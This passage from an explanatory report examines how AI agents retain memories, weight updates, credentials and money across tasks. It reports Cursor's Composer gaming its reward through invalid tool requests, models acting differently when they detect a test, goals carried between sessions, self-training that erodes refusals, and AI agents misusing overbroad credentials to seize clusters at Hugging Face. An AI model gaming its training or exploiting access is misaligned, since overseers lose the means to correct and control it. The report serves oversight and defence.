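Ordinary preferences stored in memory can also affect unrelated tasks. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents memories of users who were, for example, impatient or careful with money. In tasks where those traits were irrelevant, all eight models chose worse tool settings at rates of 38 to 83 per cent, compared with 5 to 12 per cent with neutral memories.

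This evidence supports Herd's claim that stored text can change an agent's behaviour without retraining, but support for the claim that the agent's goals will change is much weaker. An agent that applies a user's preference for thrift in the wrong place has misjudged where that preference is relevant, and an agent that returns to safer behaviour without its memory hasn't acquired new values in its weights. In the experiment by Das and colleagues, agents did derive new goals from their values, but the researchers had supplied those values. None of these studies followed an agent for months to see whether it drew conclusions about its own values and then built on them.

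Memory can also keep an agent working toward its overall objective. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) notes that agents tend to choose actions that make sense locally and lose sight of that objective, and that storing the goal explicitly in memory reduces this tendency. Storing the goal in its original wording would be safest, because *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that repeated summarising gradually distorts a memory's contents.

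### The invoice agent with memory on and off

Memory contributes to carried stock by making other things usable. It contains no money, and it gives no access unless someone has stored a password in it. The invoice agent gains accounts on suppliers' billing websites at one a week with r = 0.999, so it has about 51 after a year whether or not it has a memory. But it can use an account straight away only if its notes on that account have also survived. If accounts and notes are lost independently, the retention rate for usable accounts is the product of their two retention rates.

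| Notes on accounts | r for usable accounts | Usable after 52 weeks | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% lost each week | 0.899 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 1% lost each week | 0.989 | 39.3 | 90 |
| None lost | 0.999 | 50.6 | 999 |

In this example, which uses invented rates, reducing the loss of notes from 10 per cent to 1 per cent raises the limit tenfold. A better memory can therefore greatly increase what an agent has available without anyone granting it a new permission.

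The top row is too reassuring, however. With its memory off, the agent could still search the firm's mailbox for the suppliers' sign-up emails and reset the passwords. Doing this every week would slow it down, but it would not lose the accounts. The agent could also find out about some of its promises. If it told a supplier that it would settle a dispute by Tuesday and didn't, the supplier will probably write again on Wednesday.

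A plan is harder to reconstruct. Suppose the agent is moving 30 suppliers to a new invoice format and has finished 12. The next run can continue with the thirteenth if it has the agent's notes. Otherwise, it can see that 12 suppliers use a different format but has no sign that anyone meant to change the rest. Memory therefore helps most when an agent needs many runs to reach a goal or has to wait for an opportunity. The two-session experiments showed the second case, in which one run lacked a permission and left the goal for another run that had it.

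Memory cannot replace the access itself. If the firm closes the 51 accounts, perfect notes on them are worthless.

### Reading and deleting memories

The agent's notes also help the firm, because a clerk can open the agent's file, find a list of the accounts and close those the firm doesn't need. With memory off, the accounts would still exist but no list would, so the firm might know less about what its agent had accumulated.

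This works best when the memory is ordinary text. People cannot read an embedding, so they need the original text beside it. Huang and colleagues note that some developers choose text records for transparency and control, and recommend that users be able to delete memories and audit what an agent keeps. Software can help when there are too many entries to read. *DriftGuard* (2026) tries to identify which memory caused a change in an agent's behaviour. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks memories after the agent retrieves them but before it answers. The monitor caught 97 to 98 per cent of memory-induced violations in the two synthetic offices, but also raised many false alarms.

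Reading a note doesn't always reveal whether it is harmful. "Accept this supplier's corrections" may be sensible or disastrous, depending on facts that aren't in the note. In one set of cases, Das and colleagues found that goals passed between sessions in 71 per cent of trials. Screening by another AI model reduced this to 34 per cent. Removing the memory tool reduced it to 11 per cent rather than zero, because some agents left their notes in ordinary files instead.

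Deletion also has to reach every copy. Yang and colleagues found that planted items spread into new entries in all five memory systems, as agents acted on them and then stored a record of what they had done. With A-MEM, among later sessions that retrieved the original planted text or an entry derived from it, about 40 per cent retrieved at least one derived entry. Deleting only the original entry would have left these behind. Once the firm has removed every copy, the next run starts without the information, whereas a model's weights contain no separate entry that someone could find and delete.

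## Learning from deployment stored in model weights

Every copy of a model has the same weights. If an AI company trained the lesson about a supplier's rounding into them, the invoice agent would still have it with its memory off, and so might agents at other firms. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes both kinds of learning with one update rule:

U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁).

Here θ stands for the weights, s for what the harness stores outside them, and e for the agent's experience. An agent with a frozen model changes only s. Continual learning means continuing to learn from new tasks without losing earlier abilities, and it can change s, θ or both.

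### How experience reaches the weights

In periodic retraining, a developer collects records of past use, trains a new version of the model on them and releases it. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) divides each record into the user's task, the assistant's response and the user's next message, which may show what was wrong with the response. A model can follow a correction in its context, but loses the improvement when the correction is gone.

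The developer also has to work out how widely a correction applies. Suppose a clerk tells the invoice agent to ignore differences under £5 on one supplier's invoices. If training generalised this instruction, agents at other firms might overlook small overcharges from every supplier.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updates its models much more often. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or reject. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for staying silent. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

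0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by staying silent when *p* is below 25 per cent. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step. One model trained this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28 per cent higher.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar process for Cursor's coding agent. In each cycle, Cursor gathers billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version and deploys it if the tests show no significant decline. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

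A model can also produce its own training data. In SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model writes training data and then trains on it. In Absolute-Zero, one of the systems in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a single model alternates between writing programming problems and solving them. A program checks the answers by running the code, and the model also earns reward for writing problems it can learn from.

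Other methods change a model's weights without ordinary training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports a November experiment by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues. They gave a model with 27 billion weights access to its own weights, graded answers to maths problems and a workspace for writing code. The model could test itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing an edit. In eight reported sessions it submitted three edits, the best of which raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and nobody had independently replicated the result by late November.

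An agent can also edit a different model. *Weight Coding* (Subbian, 2026) describes an agent that inspected and changed the weights of the model behind Pinterest's image search. In live tests, users saved 8.4 to 10.7 per cent more items from the part of the system the agent had edited.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) proposes a model that keeps updating its own weights after release without changing the file its developer shipped. The file stays fixed to preserve the model's certification, since benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of stored numbers. But once the model has learned something new, it may still behave differently from the one reviewers tested.

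| Method | What goes in | What changes | How often | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | Logged tasks, responses and feedback | The weights the developer chooses to train | At a new release | The developer |
| Composer | Users' responses to the agent's work | All the weights | Up to every five hours | Cursor, after running tests |
| SEAL, Absolute-Zero | Data or problems the model writes | The model's weights | During research experiments | The researchers |
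| Fan and colleagues' self-editing | Graded answers and the model's own weights | Some of the weights | At most once per session | The model submits an edit; the researchers want a person to approve it |
| *In-Cell Learning* | New material the operator wants the model to know | The working weights, but not the released file | Repeatedly after release | The operator |

### How far this has reached frontier models

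Most deployed agents still have fixed weights between releases. *Learning on the Job* (2026) attributes this to the cost of training equipment, the need for a new safety evaluation after every update, and catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old abilities. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

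Instead, the large laboratories release new models frequently. In *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, Sullivan (2026) calculates that Anthropic released a leading model every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second half up to September. OpenAI's interval rose from 46 to 51 days. Many releases were cheaper or more specialised versions of an existing model, and the time between wholly new models changed little. A new release also does not necessarily contain anything learned from customers' use of the last one.

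Cursor comes closest to an exception. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the later Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 per cent on Cursor's own benchmark, against 64.8 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3 for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. Both rival models now have successors, and Cursor relied on freely available weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. Radical Ventures, an investor in Writer, also says that Writer's models periodically absorb recent lessons into their weights.

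Researchers at the laboratories have disagreed about how hard continual learning is to achieve. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that its absence is a major bottleneck. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026. As of late November, no large laboratory appears to have announced a flagship model whose weights change between releases.

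A developer whose models stored what they learned from deployment in their weights would have to rethink how it tests them. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, points out that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single, static model.

### Unwanted lessons

Training on real use can teach a model to exploit the way its developer records that use. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make an invalid request when it was likely to fail a task, so the failure never counted against it. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues corrected both rewards. They argue that cheating is harder to get away with when training on real users than on a benchmark, though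 this depends on users noticing the problem and on the reward reflecting what users want.

Self-training can also weaken a model's refusals. *Your Agent May Misevolve* tested the safety of several models before and after they trained on tasks they had generated or selected themselves, including Absolute-Zero models with 7 and 14 billion weights and AgentGen, a 70-billion-weight model that had practised planning in invented environments. All of these became less safe on the tests. The researchers also ran Absolute-Zero for 200 training steps on two 7-billion-weight models and measured their responses to 400 harmful requests every ten steps. Safety gradually declined during training.

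A third system, SEAgent, learned to use a computer by concentrating on tasks it had recently failed. After this training, it carried out the kind of harmful instructions it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords.

Safety dropped even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its starting level. These results may exaggerate the risk for commercial products, because some of the Absolute-Zero models started without the training that turns a raw model into a careful assistant. But AgentGen started from a model with that training, and its safety declined too. None of the systems learned from customers, and the tests measured how models handled harmful requests and risky situations, not whether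 they sought power.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

Laboratories increasingly use models to generate training data, so a model's outputs can shape its successor even if nobody trains on its work for customers. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that such data can pass on traits they don't mention, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

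1. A prompt tells one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves an animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining answers without seeing the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

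Sometimes the student says cats. Nief and colleagues wanted to know when this happens. They trained students with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original table of weights, W₀, alone and adds a correction made from two much smaller tables:

W = W₀ + cBA.

The constant c scales the correction. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so training adjusts only 64,000 numbers. A higher rank allows a more complicated correction.

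Before training, the model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, the share was 50.4 per cent at rank 32, but only 1.0 per cent at rank 2 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. At rank 32, the share fell to 12.9 per cent when the prompt left out the standard opening instructions that the model had seen in training.

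Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably. However, they studied small open models. The original experiments found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used GPT-4.1 nano, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and replaced the numbers with faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Two of five animal preferences transferred strongly, two weakly and one not significantly.

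A student may also acquire a somewhat different trait from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that a teacher favouring emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. A developer who tested a student only for its teacher's exact traits might miss such changes. But these experiments concern animals and colours, and give little reason to think that a desire for power would be transmitted through a list of numbers. Composer's training also differs from these experiments in that it adjusts all the weights and uses users' responses instead of copying a teacher.

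### Weights compared with notes and accounts

| Carrier | What it can hold | Who can use it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces in the environment | Messages and finished work | Any agent with access | Somebody changes or deletes the records |
| Notes | Facts, plans and instructions | Agents that read the same memory | Somebody deletes every copy |
| Weights | Skills, habits and some facts | Every copy of that version | The developer retrains or withdraws the model |
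| Accounts | Permission to act | Anyone with the login | Somebody closes the account |

Teardown doesn't touch the model, so a change in its weights survives, but later training can erase it. Composer could receive up to 1,752 updates a year. If each preserved 99.9 per cent of an earlier skill, only 17 per cent would remain after all of them, compared with 99 per cent after eight updates. These retention rates are invented, but they show why forgetting matters more when updates are frequent. The wolf experiment suggests that even a lesson that reaches every copy can have little effect where the prompt differs from the one used in training.

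Training cannot give an agent a supplier's money or open an account for it. A model might memorise a password in its training data, but the password would stop working when the firm changed it. In the retention formula, a new skill mainly increases *a*, the amount an agent gains in each task. If training made the invoice agent quicker at opening accounts, every copy could gather accounts faster. Training can also make an agent's notes more valuable. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found evidence that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use stored experience.

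A developer who discovers that a model has learned a bad lesson may have to go back to an earlier version, because the weights don't store the lesson as a separate entry that can be deleted. Going back also removes anything useful the model has learned since that version.

Many agents can write their own notes, but an agent usually needs its developer's cooperation to change its weights. That requirement is a substantial safeguard, although Composer's broken requests show that an agent can influence an update by controlling which of its failures count. Tests before release may miss this kind of behaviour. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behave differently there.

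AI systems are also doing more of the development work. Anthropic says that Claude now leads 26 per cent of its model research and development, where "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) notes that people still supervise this work. Developers would lose much of their control over updates if they let such systems both choose the training data and approve the results.

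### Tracing one agent's experience

Suppose the invoice agent's work produced 200,000 tokens in a week and a developer trained the next model on two billion tokens from many customers, making the agent's share 0.01 per cent. The influence of the agent's work would be easiest to detect if the model had learned a fact found nowhere else. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests this kind of learning by training a model on 20 facts in turn and then asking about them without supplying them in the prompt. A correct answer that the original model could not give must come from the training. The firm could similarly ask the new model about a supplier's habit that appears only in the firm's records.

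A skill or tendency is harder to trace because many customers' records could have produced it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) compares each student with a control whose teacher was not given the special prompt. To isolate the invoice agent's effect similarly, the developer would have to retrain the model without that agent's records. The difference between the two models might be smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs.

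Reading the data may not help either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that even if someone correctly traced a behaviour to a set of subliminal data, the connection would still be unclear. Comparing a model's internal activity before and after training can reveal an implanted behaviour, but not which agent's experience caused it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* recommends a permanent log of every update. For Composer, such a log could narrow the search to one five-hour cycle, which would still contain billions of tokens.

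## Accounts and credentials that outlast the task

A model that has learned about a firm's suppliers still needs a credential, such as a password or a digital key, to read the firm's mailbox. In SE Radio's *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management* (2026), McDaniel defines a secret as anything that can be written as plain text and grants access when used. Most secrets therefore work for anyone who has a copy, and they keep working after teardown destroys the agent that first received them.

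### Four kinds of credential

The firm could give the invoice agent access in several ways:

| Credential | How the agent gets it | What it allows | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated token | A clerk signs in and approves the agent | The parts of the clerk's own access that the clerk approved | It expires, or someone withdraws the approval |
| Service account | An administrator creates an account for software | Whatever the administrator permits | An administrator disables it |
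| API key | An online service issues a string of characters | Whatever the service permits for that key | The firm or the service cancels it |
| Certificate | A trusted authority signs a file linking a name to a cryptographic key | Proof that a program is what it claims to be | It expires, or the authority revokes it |

Security specialists call accounts and credentials non-human identities when software rather than a person uses them. A delegated token makes this distinction less clear, because the agent works through the clerk's account and may send messages under the clerk's name. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, reported in its survey *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) that 68 per cent of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's.

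A credential may also permit much more than the task requires. Roy Katmor, who runs the identity-software company Orchid Security, writes in SC Media that an agent whose job is to summarise invoices may use a service account that can also change payment details.

### One login from issue to revocation

In January, a clerk signs in to the email provider and gives the invoice agent access to the mailbox through OAuth, a standard that lets software use an account without knowing its password. The provider sends the harness two tokens. The access token opens the mailbox for perhaps an hour. The refresh token lasts much longer, and the harness can exchange it for a new access token without asking the clerk. The agent finishes its task on Friday, and the access token soon expires. On Monday, the harness uses the refresh token to get back into the mailbox, so the one-hour limit doesn't determine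 how long the agent's access lasts.

The refresh token also tends to spread, since a developer may copy it into a settings file, a test program and a backup. For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, analysed data from an attack in which malicious software searched 6,943 machines for secrets. It found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Most of the machines were automated build servers, so an ordinary office computer may hold fewer.

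Software for agents has created new places to find leaked credentials. Developers often connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and some popular setup guides show how to put a key directly into a configuration file. In 2025 GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public MCP configuration files on GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 worked. Code that developers wrote with Claude Code, a coding agent, also leaked secrets at about 2.4 times the human rate in August 2025, but by December the two rates were about equal.

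Deleting one copy of the refresh token leaves the others working. Revoking the token at the email provider disables every copy, but it also stops any other program that relies on it. GitGuardian thinks many companies leave keys in place because they don't know which programs use them and don't want to break something.

Entrust's *Agentic AI Identity Security* describes a hypothetical agent that continues to approve reconciliations with the permissions of an employee who has since moved to another role. No system fails and no policy is explicitly broken. Entrust sells identity software and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the scenario is plausible because a job change would not by itself cancel a token.

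Meanwhile, the firm may have let the agent send messages as well as read them in March, and a manager may have let it edit supplier records in May to fix one urgent mistake. An Infosecurity Magazine article sponsored by the security company RSA describes agents accumulating privileged access this way, through small grants that nobody reviews or removes. If the firm never withdraws a permission, the retention rate is 1 and the total can grow without limit. An annual review that removed half of all permissions, old and new, would limit what survived each review to one year's worth of new grants.

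The right time to revoke access depends on why the firm granted it. The agent's permission to edit supplier records should have ended in May, once it had fixed the mistake. Its access to the mailbox has no set end date, so somebody has to remember to revoke it when the clerk leaves or the firm replaces the agent.

### Orphaned, dormant and drifting identities

Kantara Initiative, a non-profit that promotes trustworthy digital identity, began by trying to extend its list of identity risks to cover agents. It found the problems different enough to need a list of their own, which it introduces in Kantara Initiative's *The Digital Identity Risk Universe* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, three of the risks concern what remains in place over time:

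- An orphaned identity is left behind after a company decommissions the agent that used it.
- A dormant credential goes unused but still works, so somebody could exploit it.
- Identity drift occurs when an agent's capabilities change while its trust and authorisation stay the same.

An old permission can become more powerful when the agent's model changes, even if nobody changes the permission. If a firm approved a mailbox login for a model that could only sort messages, and later switches to one that can negotiate with suppliers, the same login lets the agent do far more. The firm would miss this change if it reviewed only its list of permissions.

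Kantara also points out that an agent may exist for only a few seconds, and that company systems may be too slow to create and revoke permissions in that time. Agents can be copied, which makes it harder to establish which copy is accountable for an action. The framework is a draft, and Kantara deliberately leaves each organisation to score the risks itself. It is useful as a checklist, but it does not show how common any of the risks is.

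### How long leaked secrets keep working

GitGuardian has the best evidence on how long credentials last, because it tests them instead of asking companies about them. It retested credentials that it had found in public code and confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70 per cent still worked in January 2025, and just over 64 per cent in January 2026.

The loss over that last year is equivalent to a weekly retention rate of just over 0.998, close to the invented rate of 0.999 for the invoice agent's website accounts. An agent that gained one such credential a week would level off at roughly 600 credentials.

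Leaked secrets do not seem to stop working at a steady rate, however. When GitGuardian tested them, 23 per cent of those leaked in 2025 had already stopped working, compared with 36 per cent of those from 2022. These are different sets of secrets, but the pattern suggests that owners who revoke a leaked key mostly do so early, and that a key that still works after a year may well keep working for several more.

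These results may not apply to the credentials that companies issue to agents. Leaked secrets come disproportionately from people who were careless with them, so the survival rate could be too high for other credentials. It could also be too low, because GitGuardian emails people when it detects that they have published a secret, whereas the owner of an unleaked key may have no reason to think about it. GitGuardian also acknowledges that a working key may not give access to anything important.

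Certificates seem to stay valid for less time than the other secrets, probably largely because they have built-in expiry dates. In joint research with Google, GitGuardian matched 4.5 per cent of a million leaked private keys to trusted certificates. Half of the matched keys had a valid certificate when they leaked, but only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid in September 2025.

### Counting accounts and their owners

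GitGuardian detected 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in public code in 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before. About 1.28 million of them were for AI services. Many of the secrets may never have worked or may have belonged to ordinary software.

The accounts inside companies are harder to count, and most published figures come from businesses that sell products to address the problem. Orchid Security's figures appear in Katmor's column and in Security Boulevard's *When AI Agents Inherit Your Identity Dark Matter* (2026). Veza, which also sells identity software, has its own dataset. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) runs sponsored surveys of professionals, including Cloud Security Alliance (2026) and its *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026).

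| Source | Seller or sponsor | Sample and method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Boulevard, SC Media | Orchid Security | Data from companies' applications in North America and Europe | 40% of accounts orphaned; 70% of applications with excessive privileges; 67% of non-human accounts created outside central oversight |
| Veza | Veza | Data on human and non-human identities in companies | 38% of accounts dormant; 8% of identities orphaned |
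| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | 418 online responses from IT and security staff, January 2026 | 82% had discovered unknown agents; 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | Survey of organisations, published April 2026 | 53% reported agents exceeding their intended permissions |

Orchid reports a share of orphaned accounts five times as high as Veza's. The two companies have different customers and may define "orphaned" differently, so averaging their figures would make no sense. Both figures support the claim that companies often lose track of accounts. They don't measure the share of AI agents' accounts that have no owner, because they don't separate those accounts from others, some of which probably belong to people who have left.

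Counts of a company's agents vary widely depending on who does the counting. Infosecurity Magazine cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that a typical Global 500 company will have 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. The same article repeats RSA's claim that a mid-sized bank thought it had none and turned out to have more than 4,000. RSA, which was about to launch a product for finding agents, does not name the bank. Part of the gap may come from differing definitions of an agent, since software companies now build agents into products their customers already use.

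### Where the 82 per cent comes from

The same sponsored article says that 82 per cent of organisations have unknown AI agents running in their systems. It credits CSA but doesn't mention who paid for the survey. The figure comes from *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, a report commissioned and financed by Token Security, which sells software for discovering and managing agents. The company also helped write the questions, and CSA's analysts interpreted the answers.

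In CSA's survey, 82 per cent of enterprises had discovered previously unknown agents during the past year, and 41 per cent said this had happened several times. In its headline, CSA says that 82 per cent "have" unknown agents, but the survey cannot establish how many have them at any given time. A company that found one forgotten agent and immediately shut it down would count towards the 82 per cent, while one with hundreds of unknown agents would not if it had never looked for them.

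The finding that only 21 per cent of organisations have a formal process for retiring agents is more relevant to persistence. It suggests that most rely on somebody remembering to close the accounts. Some will remember, so not all of the other 79 per cent have abandoned credentials. CSA uses the term "retirement debt" for the permissions that build up when agents stay in place after their work is over.

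### The Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' accounts on other services, such as Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client note from the law firm McDermott, reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens.

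From 8 to 18 August, intruders used stolen Salesloft Drift tokens to copy large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. The stolen tokens included refresh tokens. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025). The intruders also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August, according to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*.

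Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were genuine, so the attack did not require a security flaw in Salesforce. A strong password would not have protected a customer, since OAuth lets software access an account without the password. A customer that had stopped using Drift but never disconnected it could have been just as exposed as one that used it every day.

According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft asked customers on 20 August to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens, but did not tell them the tokens had been stolen. Google gave that warning only six days later. Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the Drift tokens, and Google revoked the affected ones for its own services. These revocations abruptly ended access that had carried over from one conversation to the next for as long as a customer used the product.

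Companies had given Drift, a chat agent, lasting access so that it could do its job, and outsiders used that access to steal data. None of these reports describes Drift itself misusing anything.

### One credential for several clusters

AI agents carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) traces how they moved through the company's systems after breaking in. trackr.live's summary of that account, *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, emphasises that nearly every later step relied on credentials the systems were built to accept or on permissions already granted.

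The agents read secrets stored in one of Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. One file-like object held 136 keys. The secrets also included the credential for a connector, a program that linked internal services. Hugging Face had used this credential in several clusters, and it had the highest administrative rights. An agent used it to gain full control of two clusters within one second. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts this at 22:43 UTC on 11 July and attributes the excessive rights to a mistake in setting up the account.

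A single credential gave the agents control of all the clusters at once, which might otherwise have taken many separate steps. They would have had to find a credential for each cluster if access had been separate, and more limited rights would have let them reach the clusters without controlling them.

The agents also found a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. With it they could create valid tokens instead of stealing them. Each token was short-lived, but that offered little protection because the agents could make new ones as long as the key worked.

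Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials by the time OpenAI asked it to.

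The agents therefore had this access for about two days at most, from the evening of 11 July to the cut-off on 13 July, and retained very little of it. But their gain was unusually large because the credential already existed when they arrived. In the retention formula, credentials an organisation keeps can raise *a*, the amount gained in a task, for anyone who finds them, even an agent that has only just started.

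### Exposure and misuse

Standing access is permission that stays valid when no task needs it. It gives power to whoever holds the key, whether that is next week's invoice agent, the firm or an intruder. If the harness loads a key from a settings file every Monday, that key is part of what the agent carries from one task to the next. Once somebody publishes the key on GitHub, anyone who finds it has the same access.

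Most of the figures on credential sprawl measure how many credentials are available for misuse. GitGuardian shows that many published keys work, and Orchid and Veza report accounts that could be misused. Actual misuse is documented in the Drift case, where people misused an agent's credentials, and in the Hugging Face case, where agents misused somebody else's credentials during a test of their ability to attack computer systems. The Hugging Face case shows that agents can misuse credentials, but a single case can't establish how often ordinary office agents do so.

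The CSA surveys report shares of organisations, so they don't show how often agents commit violations. In the survey that Token Security paid for, 65 per cent of respondents reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year, and in Zenity's, 53 per cent of organisations reported agents exceeding their permissions. An organisation with one violation counts the same as one with a thousand. An incident can also be an accident or the work of an outsider. CSA's March survey found that two thirds of organisations can't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, so many of them would have trouble recognising a violation.

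None of these figures counts agents that kept a credential after one task and used it in another. The firm could check its own agent by comparing the mailbox's login records with the dates and instructions of each task. If the agent edited supplier records in July with the permission it received to deal with the mistake in May, it used access accumulated from an earlier task. An unused permission would still be a risk, but the firm could remove it before anyone used it.

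## Money, computers and paid help under an agent's control

The invoice agent can use a mailbox login to read the firm's letters, but not to buy anything. Suppose the firm also gives the agent a card with a limit of £50 a week, of which it usually spends £30. If the limit resets every Monday, the unspent £20 disappears and the retention rate is zero. If the firm instead pays £50 a week into a wallet and never takes back what is left, the agent controls £1,040 after a year. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference comes only from the firm's choice of account.

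### Who owns it and who can freeze it

An agent is not a legal person, so a person or company owns whatever the agent uses. But the agent may also be able to spend the owner's money, and the owner may not be able to stop it.

| Resource | Legal owner | Who can freeze it | What survives the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual card with a limit | The account holder owns the money behind it | The account holder or the card company | Nothing on a used single-use card; otherwise whatever the limit still allows |
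| Payment wallet | Whoever opened it | The owner or the wallet company | The balance, until someone spends or withdraws it |
| Cryptocurrency key | Usually whoever funded the wallet | Nobody for bitcoin; the issuer for some dollar-backed coins | The whole balance, if a copy of the key survives |
| Cloud account | The customer who signed up | The customer or the provider | Any credit, and every machine still running |
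| Rented machine | The provider, while the customer has the right to use it | The customer or the provider | Files and programs, as long as somebody pays the rent |

The cryptocurrency key is the hardest of these to take back. It is a secret number, and nobody can revoke it the way the email provider could revoke the mailbox token. If the agent has saved a copy elsewhere, the firm has to move the coins before the agent does. If teardown destroys the only copy, the coins still exist but nobody can spend them.

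A spending limit works only if the agent can't change it. Privacy.com, which issues virtual cards, offers a connector for Claude. According to Anthropic's *Privacy.com*, the connector's tools can create, pause, reopen and close cards, and change their spending limits. An agent with these tools can therefore change its own limit unless something makes it ask a person first.

When an AI assistant requests a bank transfer or cryptocurrency payment through the business-banking service Meow, the service records a draft, and the money moves only after a person approves it on Meow's website. Meow enforces this on its own server, so it applies to every assistant, however its developer has configured it. An agent could be connected to such an account for years without being able to spend from it without a person's approval.

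The card industry is still working out how a seller can tell that an agent has permission to buy something. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, has proposed a consistent way to communicate the customer's intent along with the payment details. It asked for comments by 30 September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*. Sellers can also block agents, as Amazon has done with Meta's Muse. However, The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that Amazon's chief executive has indicated the company is in talks with others that want to run shopping agents.

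### Claude Duet's purchase rules

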